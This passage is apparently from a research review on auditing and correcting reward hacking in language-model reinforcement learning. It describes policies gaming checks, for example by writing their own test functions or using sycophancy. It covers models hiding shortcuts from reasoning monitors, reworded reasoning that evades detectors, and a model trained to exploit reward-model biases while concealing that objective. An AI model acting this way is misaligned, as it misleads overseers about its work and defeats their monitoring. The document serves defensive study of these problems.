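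Tests on more datasets of exploits would give a better estimate, but until recently results were hard to compare because each dataset had its own labels, format and evaluation procedure. *RH-Detect* (2026) puts relevant parts of eleven public datasets into a common format and uses them to test six language models from five families as detectors.

### Why a fixed test set cannot predict training

Suppose two auditors each miss 8.6% of the exploits in a test. The first misses them at random, so it will usually catch a policy that relies on any one exploit. The second catches every exploit except those of one kind, which make up 8.6% of the test. A policy trained against the second auditor can switch to that kind, and the miss rate then climbs towards 100%.

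*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves a related result about methods that remove a known bias, such as a preference for length, from a reward model. It distinguishes the audit distribution, the fixed collection of responses used for testing, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses a policy writes after training on the reward. A typical method estimates how much reward each extra unit of length earns on the audit distribution and subtracts that amount. The measured dependence on length is then zero by construction on those responses, so testing for it there again will always give a pass.

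What the policy learns also depends on its starting model. Under the usual KL penalty, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

It still favours the kinds of response the starting model π₀ tended to write. If that model's longer answers also tend to be less confident, rewarding length lowers confidence, and removing the reward raises it again.

The effect is easy to calculate when the reward is a weighted sum of features that are normally distributed in the starting model's responses. Training then shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the reward gives w points per unit of length, removing that term changes any feature's average by −w/β times its covariance with length.

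In the invented cases below, w and β are both 1, true quality depends only on accuracy, and each row has a different starting model.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
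| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses four starting models in a setting of this kind. The audit responses, the original reward and the corrected reward are the same in all four cases, so any benchmark calculated from them gives the same result for all four, even if it also includes the true quality of every audit response. They prove that such a benchmark can't guarantee success, but they don't show how often a correction that passes will fail.

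They also found an example in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a leading reward model and a penalty on length, using four random seeds for each penalty weight. As the weight rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The models' stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it is less clear how. The policy may have earned reward by sounding more confident, or shorter answers may have left less room for hedging and working out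 the facts.

Published corrections for bias can also pass one test and fail another. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that adjusts scores for length after the reward model has been trained. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns by comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish that a bias had been removed without moving elsewhere.

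The theorem covers corrections that target a named feature, so it does not apply directly to an auditor that judges whole responses. But the same reasoning applies, because an AUC is also calculated from a fixed set of responses, and correcting the reward with an auditor changes which responses the policy later writes.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward is enough to distinguish the four outcomes, provided that true quality and every unwanted feature are measured in both. In practice, they recommend a short training run, or picking the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, with at least two different starting models. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Measuring true quality is the hard part because it requires known answers or careful human review for some of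 the prompts.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests detectors that read a model's activations, using responses from the base model and from three training runs that had learned to hack, sampled at step 400. The test exploits therefore come from policies under real optimisation pressure. If an auditor will be used to correct rewards, its test should also include responses from a policy trained against it, because only that training selects for exploits that the auditor misses.

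### Comparing checkpoints

An audit of a training run can also look for change over time. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a language model judge grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. To know when hacking began, they planted a bias by using two judges, one that graded normally and one that added 0.5 points whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy model on the total score.

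They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the total score was clearly higher than the normal grade and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. Both conditions depend on thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations, took the most frequent result as the reference step and kept the full range as a margin. Hacking developed in six of their eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. A developer who waits until late in training for the first audit may therefore miss the exploits that look most like good work.

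Their detection agent sees the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the difference, and measures how common that shortcut is at various steps. It then narrows down when the shortcut began by repeatedly halving the interval, and checks high-scoring answers to confirm it. If no proposed shortcut passes these checks, the agent raises no alarm.

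The table compares this agent with two alternatives that used the same language model, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on its usual Opus model. It gives each method's total error in training steps over the runs in which that method detected hacking.

| Method | Runs missed | Total error | Total distance outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent | 0 of 6 | 120 | 11 |
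| Claude Code, same model | 0 of 6 | 198 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 | 172 |

The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed all three runs on medical questions. The planted features in those runs included reassuring closing phrases, which look natural in any one medical answer and become noticeable as a problem only when similar phrases start to appear in almost every answer. Showing the monitor the scores as well didn't help.

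An ordinary benchmark could also have missed the damage. After training on instruction-following tasks with the bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instruction following, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher, with 10.5 against 8.5.

The comparison of detectors covers only six runs, so a single run can have a large effect on the result. One run, in which the shortcut spread gradually, accounts for 82 of the detection agent's 120 steps of error. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Each run had only one planted bias, and Wang and colleagues leave mixtures of biases for later work.

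### Reading an agent's trajectory

When the policy is an agent, it may cheat and still give a final answer that looks fine, so the auditor needs the trajectory (the record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results). A strong language model can read every trajectory, but this is expensive during training. Belenky and colleagues instead used a laptop to train a network of 14 million parameters that turns a trajectory into 128 numbers. A simple classifier then uses those numbers to estimate the probability of a hack. They estimate that each trajectory costs roughly a millionth of a dollar in electricity, compared with about a cent for a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

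On the same 442 test trajectories, the small network had an AUC of 0.965 and the judge 0.951. When each was set to flag 5% of clean trajectories, the network caught 91% of hacks and the judge 71%. The network had the advantage of training on other tasks from the same dataset, with hacks by the same three agent models. Belenky and colleagues did not test it on other agents.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a clean trajectory. The 219 clean examples all came from agents that had not been told to hack. Belenky and colleagues then added to the clean set 248 trajectories from agents that had been told to hack but earned no reward by doing so. The network's AUC fell to 0.947, which implies an AUC of about 0.93 on the added trajectories alone, and its catch rate fell to 83%. The judge gave the added trajectories a median suspicion score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for the original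 clean ones.

Whether the judge was wrong depends on the purpose of the audit. About half of this group in the full dataset earned no reward, and some of those agents may have tried to cheat and failed. A failed attempt needs no correction if the aim is to correct rewards, but the judge may have been right to flag it if the aim is to learn how the model tends to behave.

Both detectors also rely on what the agent writes about its own actions. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning from the test trajectories, the network's AUC fell to 0.62. A second network trained without reasoning reached an AUC of 0.76 and caught 23% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The commands contain more evidence than these networks used, because the language model judges in the original Terminal-Wrench tests still had an AUC of 0.92 without the reasoning. A larger detector might therefore not need the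 agent's reasoning.

An agent can change its wording more easily than its actions. Belenky and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language without changing the commands, and seven then escaped detection. In an artificial sequence of tokens, changing one token raised the detector's estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877. An agent trained against this detector could probably find such weaknesses, though nobody had trained one.

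The most useful evidence tends to come early in a trajectory. Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. In hacking trajectories, 54% of the total change came from the first fifth, where agents typically inspected the checker before exploiting it. Deleting the most influential action also lowered the judge's AUC from 0.951 to 0.939, while deleting a random action lowered it to 0.943. This small difference is weak evidence that the network and the judge rely on the same actions. If the most useful evidence also comes early for other agents, a monitor could raise an alarm while the task is still running.

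### What a clean audit supports

An auditor with a 6.8% false-positive rate flags about 68 of every 1,000 good responses, so even a clean audit usually includes some flags. An audit is clean if people, or a test with known answers, checked the flagged responses and found no exploits. If an auditor that catches a share h of exploits screens n responses and the audit is clean, the true share of exploits is below about 3/(nh), at 95% confidence. For 1,000 responses and a catch rate of 91.4%, the limit is 0.33%. If the auditor catches only 30% of some unfamiliar exploit, the limit for that exploit is 1%. If the catch rate is unknown, the audit gives no limit.

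Careful review of a random sample avoids this problem because it does not depend on the auditor. If reviewers find no exploits in 300 randomly chosen responses, then less than about 1% of all responses contain exploits that the reviewers can recognise.

The conclusion also applies only to the measured features. Lamparth and colleagues say that even a good audit of the trained policy certifies "no substitution within the measured panel". For example, a developer might accurately report that at step 2,000, on prompts like those tested, fewer than 0.33% of answers were sycophantic exploits of the kinds in the auditor's test set, and that length, stated confidence and factual accuracy had not worsened. Further training or another change to the reward will change the policy's responses, so the developer will need to repeat the audit on the new ones.

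## Correcting the reward during training

In the second stage of ARA, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy, which starts from the same language model as the attacker. The policy earns the proxy reward R multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the auditor's suspicion grows, a correction called gating:

R_gated = R · A^γ

A is the auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine. The exponent γ sets how steeply the reward falls. Beigi and colleagues set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length, and to 3 for code gaming.

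### How much reward the gate removes

In the revised paper, the auditor's average scores on the reward-matched test are 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits (0.82 and 0.19 in the February version). With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. An average exploit would therefore need about 18 times the proxy reward of an average genuine response to receive the same corrected reward.

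The measured advantage is somewhat smaller. Across the three tasks, genuine responses kept 79–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%, a ratio between 11 and 15. Squaring the average A understates how much reward exploits keep, because squaring each score first gives more weight to the high ones. Two exploits with A = 0.02 and A = 0.40 also average 0.21, but the first keeps almost none of its reward and the second keeps 16%.

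The gate also changes how responses rank within each group. Among exploits, the correlation between proxy reward and gated reward was slightly negative, from −0.04 to −0.25, so a higher proxy reward did not usually bring a higher gated reward. Among genuine responses, the correlation was 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.72 and 0.75 for the other two tasks, so the policy can still learn which genuine responses are better, but from a noisier signal.

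As Beigi and colleagues raised γ from zero, hacking fell and quality rose until γ reached the values they chose. Beyond that, hacking kept falling but quality fell too. This is plausible because raising γ from 2 to 4 cuts the share of reward that an average good response keeps from 79% to 63%. It also cuts an average exploit's share from 4% to 0.2%, but this hardly matters because 4% was already too little to make the exploit worthwhile. A developer can find the turning point only by measuring true quality at several values of γ.

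### Negative rewards and the choice of zero

Multiplying by a number below 1 lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one. If a good response and an exploit both score −2, then with γ = 2 the gate changes the good response's reward to −1.58 and the exploit's to −0.09, so the exploit gets the higher reward.

This could easily happen by accident, since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero and a reward model may give many ordinary responses negative scores. Beigi and colleagues do not specify how they scale rewards or handle negative ones. Their high-scoring responses average about 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. The problem would not arise on that scale, but anyone applying the formula to another reward model would need to check for negative scores.

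The zero point of the reward scale matters even when every reward is positive. For example, if one good answer has R = 1 and A = 0.95 and another has R = 2 and A = 0.85, their gated rewards are 0.90 and 1.45, so the second ranks higher. Adding 10 to every R would change nothing in ordinary RLHF, but here it changes the gated rewards to 9.93 and 8.67, so the first ranks higher. With a large offset, small differences in the auditor's confidence outweigh real differences in reward.

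One remedy is to choose a floor R₀, such as the score of a typical bad response, raise any lower score to it, and use R₀ + (R − R₀) · A^γ as the reward. Suspicion then always lowers a reward towards R₀. With a floor of −3, the two responses that scored −2 end at −2.21 and −2.96, with the more suspicious one lower.

### Results against other defences

Beigi and colleagues compared the gate with seven alternatives. Four were ordinary reinforcement learning, a KL penalty, ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and InFoRM, which limits how much information the reward model's internal representation can carry. The other three were an average of several reward models, Adv-RM, and a reward model retrained on the ARA attacker's responses. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

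| Training | Sycophantic answers | Helpfulness | Tokens per response | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InFoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Average of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
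| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on ARA's attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA's gate | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The gate prevented over 90% of the increase in sycophancy and length that ordinary training caused, and reduced helpfulness by only 0.6 points. It was less successful with code. At the end of training, 18.4% of solutions still involved gaming, almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning. Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with gaming rates of 21.8% and 16.2%, respectively.

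A KL penalty limits every change in the policy, good or bad, which probably explains why it lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. The gate acts mainly on responses the auditor rates as likely exploits. In ordinary training, the share of responses below the auditor's boundary grew to 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code.

Part of the gate's effect may still come from the KL penalty. The gated policy also has a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, and shrinking all rewards increases the penalty's relative weight. If an uninformative auditor gave every response A = 0.5, the gate would cut each reward to a quarter, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.2. The ablations are consistent with this explanation. The auditor trained on randomly chosen attacker responses was little better than guessing, yet gating with it ended at 49.2% sycophancy,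 238 tokens and 39.6% gaming, only a little better than the KL penalty alone. The further fall to 36.4% sycophancy, 157 tokens and 18.4% gaming is a better estimate of what accurate detection contributes.

Gating with an auditor trained on a different exploit gave similar results. The starting rates in these experiments match those of Llama-2-7B. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as far as one trained on length. But it cut code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, about the same as the 47.9% that Llama-2-7B reached with the KL penalty alone. Training one auditor on all three exploits avoided most of this weakness, bringing sycophancy to 39.2%, average length to 165 tokens and code gaming to 21.4%.

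The comparison favours the gate in one respect, because the auditor's training used some ground truth and several of the alternatives, such as the KL penalty and the average of reward models, use none.

### Gating or retraining

A developer who has collected exploits could retrain the reward model on them instead of adding a gate. With the same attacks, the gate did better than retraining on every measure in the table, with sycophancy 6.7 points lower, gaming 13.9 points lower and helpfulness 8.2 points higher. For code, how the exploits were used seems to matter more than where they came from, since replacing Adv-RM's attacks with ARA's lowered gaming by only 4.1 points.

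Beigi and colleagues argue that the gap exists because retraining is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the auditor acts continuously. This explanation is weak because the auditor is frozen too, and a retrained reward model also scores every response. The policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in either one.

Other differences could explain the result. A retrained reward model has to reflect both ordinary preferences and how likely a response is to be an exploit in one score, and its lower helpfulness suggests that it came to reflect preferences less well. The gate leaves the original score unchanged and adds a network that only has to separate exploits from good responses. That network also trained on new exploits throughout the game. It does seem to have learned something fairly general, since its AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 on a test set that Beigi and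 colleagues designed to make alignment with the preference direction misleading. The gate also has an adjustable strength, γ, set separately for code.

Plotting hacking over time under both methods would test the original explanation. If the policy gradually learns to exploit the retrained reward model but not the gate, the gap between the two methods should widen as training continues. Another test would be to keep updating the auditor during the second stage and measure how much that reduces hacking.

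Beigi and colleagues also argue that freezing the auditor is safe because it has already faced an attacker trained to evade it, and ordinary training puts less pressure on it. Their training settings only partly support this. The policy's learning rate is half the attacker's, which slows it down. But its KL weight is also half the attacker's (0.05 against 0.1), so it can move further from the starting model for the same reward.

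The policy also benefits from a higher A, which raises its reward directly. Suppose a response has R = 0.9 and a change of wording raises A by 10%. The attacker gains 0.5 · log 1.1, or about 0.05, whatever A was. The policy gains 0.008 if A was 0.21, 0.07 if it was 0.6 and 0.12 if it was 0.8. The policy therefore has less incentive than the attacker to disguise an exploit that the auditor clearly detects, but more incentive to improve the disguise of one that already partly passes the audit. It also faces an auditor that no longer adapts. The claim of milder pressure may hold early in training, but a developer should not rely on it for a long run.

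### What a caught exploit should score

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that reliably correcting a reward from a pass/fail check requires outside information about which answers are right. The check can return the same results whether every passing response is correct or some are exploits, and training then proceeds identically and leaves the same record in both cases. A monitor that relies on the record alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and no correction based on that record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without risking correct answers. The proof does not cover a monitor with separate knowledge of what the task requires.

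A stronger check, such as a full test suite or a careful human review, provides the missing information but may cost too much to run on every response. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use a limited number of strong checks. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

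Let a be the reward for passing the quick check and b the reward for failing it. Giving a caught exploit b, the reward it should have received, can be too generous. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0 in a group of one exploit and three honest failures, all four responses receive 0, so the exploit is penalized no more than the honest failures.

| Treatment of the exploit | Its reward | Its advantage | Advantage of each failure |
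|---|---|---|---|
| Not caught | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward cut by 80% | 0.2 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Treated as a failure (b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected (2b − a) | −1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

Changing the exploit's reward from a to b makes all four rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the detection. Changing it to 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it, exactly reverses the original advantages. Training then moves the policy away from the exploit as strongly as the original reward would have moved it towards the exploit.

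In the second row, gating reduces the exploit's reward, but that reward is still the highest in the group, so training continues to reinforce the exploit. Many GRPO implementations also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which practically cancels the reduction. Rewards of 0.2, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages after division. Beigi and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't compare responses in groups, but it can also reinforce a gated exploit if honest attempts at a hard problem get almost no reward. This may be one reason some code gaming survived the gate.

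When a group contains a correct answer, a reward of zero can be enough to put each hack below the group's average, as it was in the example of Xiaomi's correction. The reflected reward matters most on problems the policy cannot yet solve honestly, because there no correct answer raises the group's average.

Reward models give graded scores, so there may be no single b. Li and colleagues also derive a version for groups with varied rewards, which reflects the exploit's score around the average score of the other responses. If an exploit scores 3.5 and the others score 1, 1.5 and 2, its corrected score is 2 × 1.5 − 3.5 = −0.5. Its advantage changes from +1.5 to −1.5, and the score differences among the other three stay the same. This version requires a strong check of every possible exploit in the group.

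### Which responses to check

An uncaught exploit does the most damage when few other responses in its group pass. In a group of 16, with advantages divided by the standard deviation, a lone passing response has an advantage of 3.75. If four responses pass, each has 1.68, and if twelve pass, each has 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups in order, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. They prove that this rule leaves the least total advantage on exploits of any rule that chooses whole groups by pass count and gives every caught exploit the same reward. The proof assumes that the value of a check does not rise with the number of passes in the group.

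They tested the method on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3-4B. The policy could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader ran instead of the real tests. Each run lasted 40 steps and began from a checkpoint at which about a quarter of the responses were exploits. The table shows the results for one random seed.

| Groups checked | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits in the last 10 steps | Strong checks used |
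|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 53.4% | 0 |
| 8 random groups per step | b | 42.5% | 4,069 |
| 8 groups with fewest passes | b | 46.4% | 3,348 |
| 8 groups with fewest passes | 2b − a | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| Random groups, a third of passes | 2b − a | 36.3% | 2,451 |
| Fewest passes first, a third of passes | 2b − a | 0.08% | 1,385 |

Checking the right groups and using the reflected reward together removed almost all exploits, and the number of checks fell because fewer responses were passing by cheating. Checking the right groups did not help when caught exploits received b, and the reflected reward did little when the groups were random. Two more seeds gave the same pattern for the last two rows. With a reward of b, even checking every passing response was unreliable, leaving exploit rates between 1.4% and 21.1% across three seeds.

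The difference between random checks and the fewest-passes rule is larger than exploit counts alone suggest. Under random checks, between 84% and 95% of late responses contained their own test function, including nearly all of the correct ones. A correct answer that also replaces the tests receives full reward, so the behavior persists and becomes cheating whenever the policy cannot solve a problem. Under the fewest-passes rule, less than 0.4% of late responses contained their own test function.

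The budget has a threshold, much like the audit rate in an inspection game. Checking 20% of passing responses was enough in both seeds that Li and colleagues tried, but at 10%, exploits ended at 40% and 45%. A heavier penalty did not make up for fewer checks, although it can in the inspection game. A penalty of −11.5 instead of −2.5 held exploits down for about 15 steps, but then they returned and reached 45% within ten steps of further training. Dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels the size of a penalty, and no response in a group of 16 can have an advantage below −3.75. In a single run, multiplying the correction by 3.1 after the division did work, leaving 0.04% exploits with only 10% of passes checked.

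Statisticians would suggest checking responses at random instead and scaling up each correction to account for the ones not checked. On average, this reproduces the effect of checking everything. On a second task, in which Qwen2.5-3B solves arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by changing the target number, two such methods suppressed exploits, but their policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer held-out problems than policies trained with the fewest-passes rule. A policy trained with every pass checked came within about two points of those trained with the rule, which used 28% as many checks. The loss therefore comes from the noise in the scaled-up corrections, rather than from trying to reproduce the effect of checking everything.

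Li and colleagues committed to their comparisons and predictions in advance, and some of the predictions failed, which makes the results more credible. They tested small models on two tasks, and 40 steps are too few to rule out cheating returning later. The strong checks were also cheap and assumed to be reliable. With human reviewers, the budget would limit the number of checks and some verdicts would be wrong.

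### Correcting the update instead of the reward

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes another use for strong checks, called projected audit correction, which changes the update to the policy's parameters rather than the reward. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction g that most quickly raises the chance of passing the weaker check. The strong checks are used to estimate the direction h that most quickly raises the chance of an exploit. The method removes the component of h along g, then moves the parameters a distance λ in the direction opposite to the remainder.

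A two-parameter example shows why the correction uses a projection. Suppose g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary training raises the pass rate at a speed of 1, of which 0.6 comes from exploits and 0.4 from correct answers. The part of h perpendicular to g is (0, 0.8), so the correction is −λ(0, 0.8), which lowers the growth of exploits by 0.64λ. Because the correction does not affect the pass rate and every passing answer is either an exploit or correct, the growth of correct answers rises by the same amount. With λ = 2, exploits shrink at a speed of 0.68 and correct answers grow at 1.68. With λ below about 0.94, exploits still grow, but more slowly than in ordinary training.

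The method worked well in a small test. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the weak check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the weak check, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every passing answer got a strong check, and 95.2% when a quarter of them did.

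The projection transferred badly to a larger model. Li and colleagues tried it on the arithmetic puzzles, where the original version ruined the policy in one step. After they adapted it to their optimizer, the exploit rate still rose from about 25% to 64.8%. The rate ended at 15.2% without the projection and at 0.08% with the fewest-passes rule. Each figure comes from one run, and the original guarantees do not carry over to the adapted version. A plausible cause of the failure is that the reward continues to reinforce exploits at every step, and the correction may not oppose the part of this reinforcement along g. If λ is too small or the estimate of h is too noisy, the reinforcement outweighs the correction. Changing the reward of a caught exploit removes the reinforcement directly, so it looks like the safer choice for now.

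### How training selects for what the detector misses

Each of these corrections suppresses some exploits more than others, so training shifts the policy toward the exploits it suppresses least. Suppose two kinds of exploit both have a proxy reward of 0.9. The auditor gives one kind A = 0.1 and the other A = 0.8, so with γ = 2 their gated rewards are 0.009 and 0.576. Under a KL weight of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the second kind to the first by exp(0.567/0.05), or about 84,000. If the policy began with one exploit of the second kind for every thousand of the first, it would end with 84 for every one. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move in the same direction. The auditor would flag fewer responses as training continued, and the developer might take that as progress.

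The effect is especially troublesome when the detector reads what a model writes about its own behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model came to mention shortcuts much less often but kept taking them, and the share it left unmentioned grew. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

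Li and colleagues warn that if a strong check has blind spots of its own, training would push the policy towards them. For example, if a full test suite never tries an empty input, programs that fail on empty inputs would keep their full reward.

A developer can check whether the policy is learning to evade the gate by keeping some evidence out of the reward. They can run a second detector that reads something different from the first, such as the agent's actions instead of its reasoning, and keep its verdicts out of the reward. They can also run strong checks on a small random sample of responses and use the results only for measurement. If the gate flags fewer responses while the random sample contains as many exploits as before, the policy is learning to evade it. The developer can then add the missed exploits to the auditor's training data and return to a checkpoint from before the evasion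 began. Using the second detector to choose between checkpoints is a weak form of training against it, so its verdicts become less informative each time.

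## Auditing a finished model that has learned to please reward models

All of these corrections act while the policy is still learning. If they miss enough exploits, the finished model may have picked up a general tendency to do whatever it has learned that reward models score highly, not just a set of specific exploits. It could then adopt a new exploit just from reading about it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained such a model at Anthropic and ran a blind auditing game in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it.

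### Making the model

Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases for reward models. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it does not belong, and to Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A Claude model wrote 522,670 documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and blog posts, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to predict the next word in these documents. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, the trained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. At this stage it had learned about the biases but barely exploited them.

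Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, reserving the other five. They instructed the model to maximise its reward model score and let it plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the planning, removed every conversation in which a reserved bias could have applied, and trained the model to imitate the 74,177 answers that remained. Finally, they ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model. A Claude model checked which of the 47 biases each answer exploited, and the answer earned points for them. A real reward model would have hindered this training because real ones penalise these behaviours.

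After the imitation stage, the model revealed its secret too easily for an interesting audit. When asked why it used the odd Python style, it mentioned reward model biases in 23% of its answers. One of the 47 biases was meant to prevent this. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that acknowledge the influence of reward model errors. A quarter of the reinforcement learning prompts were attempts to extract the secret. Revealing it could lower the reward by 5 points, while all the other biases together could raise it by at most 2. On new extraction attempts, the share of answers that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%.

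### Evidence of a general objective

The model may have learned a separate habit for each of the 47 biases it exploits. The five held-back biases test whether it learned something more general, because it had read about them but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. The table shows how often answers exploited a bias when they had the opportunity. The original model's rates are above zero because ordinary answers sometimes match a bias anyway, as when a recipe contains chocolate.

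| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-back biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Exploitation of the held-back biases more than doubled after the documents stage, although neither later stage rewarded it. Five held-back biases are a small sample, but two other ways of dividing the 52 gave similar results. When Marks and colleagues skipped the documents, the model exploited biases much less, so reading about reward models seems to have driven the behaviour.

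The researchers also tested whether the model would exploit biases it had not encountered before. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported, for example, that reward models give higher scores to answers with unnecessary blocks of code, and then asked about a different article. The model sometimes added a block of code to its answer. To rule out general suggestibility, they repeated the test with articles that attributed the preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The difference between the two conditions was close to zero before the model was trained to exploit biases and rose steadily during that training.

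Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including unfamiliar ones. By this definition, the model had the objective of pleasing reward models. The definition doesn't specify how the network represents the objective.

### The game

The teams had about a day to look for anything concerning. The organisers planned to then show them one odd behaviour, a tendency to end poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, and give them about two more days to explain it. The training conversations contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, which was a held-back bias. To win, a team had to explain that the behaviour arose because the model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, and list more than 90% of those biases.

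Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million text sequences, about one in 10,000 of which came from the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model.

Two teams could also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that breaks a model's activations down into a few active "features" chosen from a very long list. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training passages on which it is most active, so they can also use an SAE to find relevant training data. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the invented biases. Getting the full list was easy after that, because the model listed all 52 when asked about the Oxford study.

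| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never discovered | 14+ | 70+ |

One researcher found Team 1's solution by feeding the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and reading through the features that became active. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one about reward model biases, and the passages that activated it most strongly came from the invented documents.

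Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They wrote the opening of a fake hidden scratchpad that broke off at a reminder not to mention something. Some of the hundreds of continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when they found one of the documents by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a fictional name that Claude models overuse.

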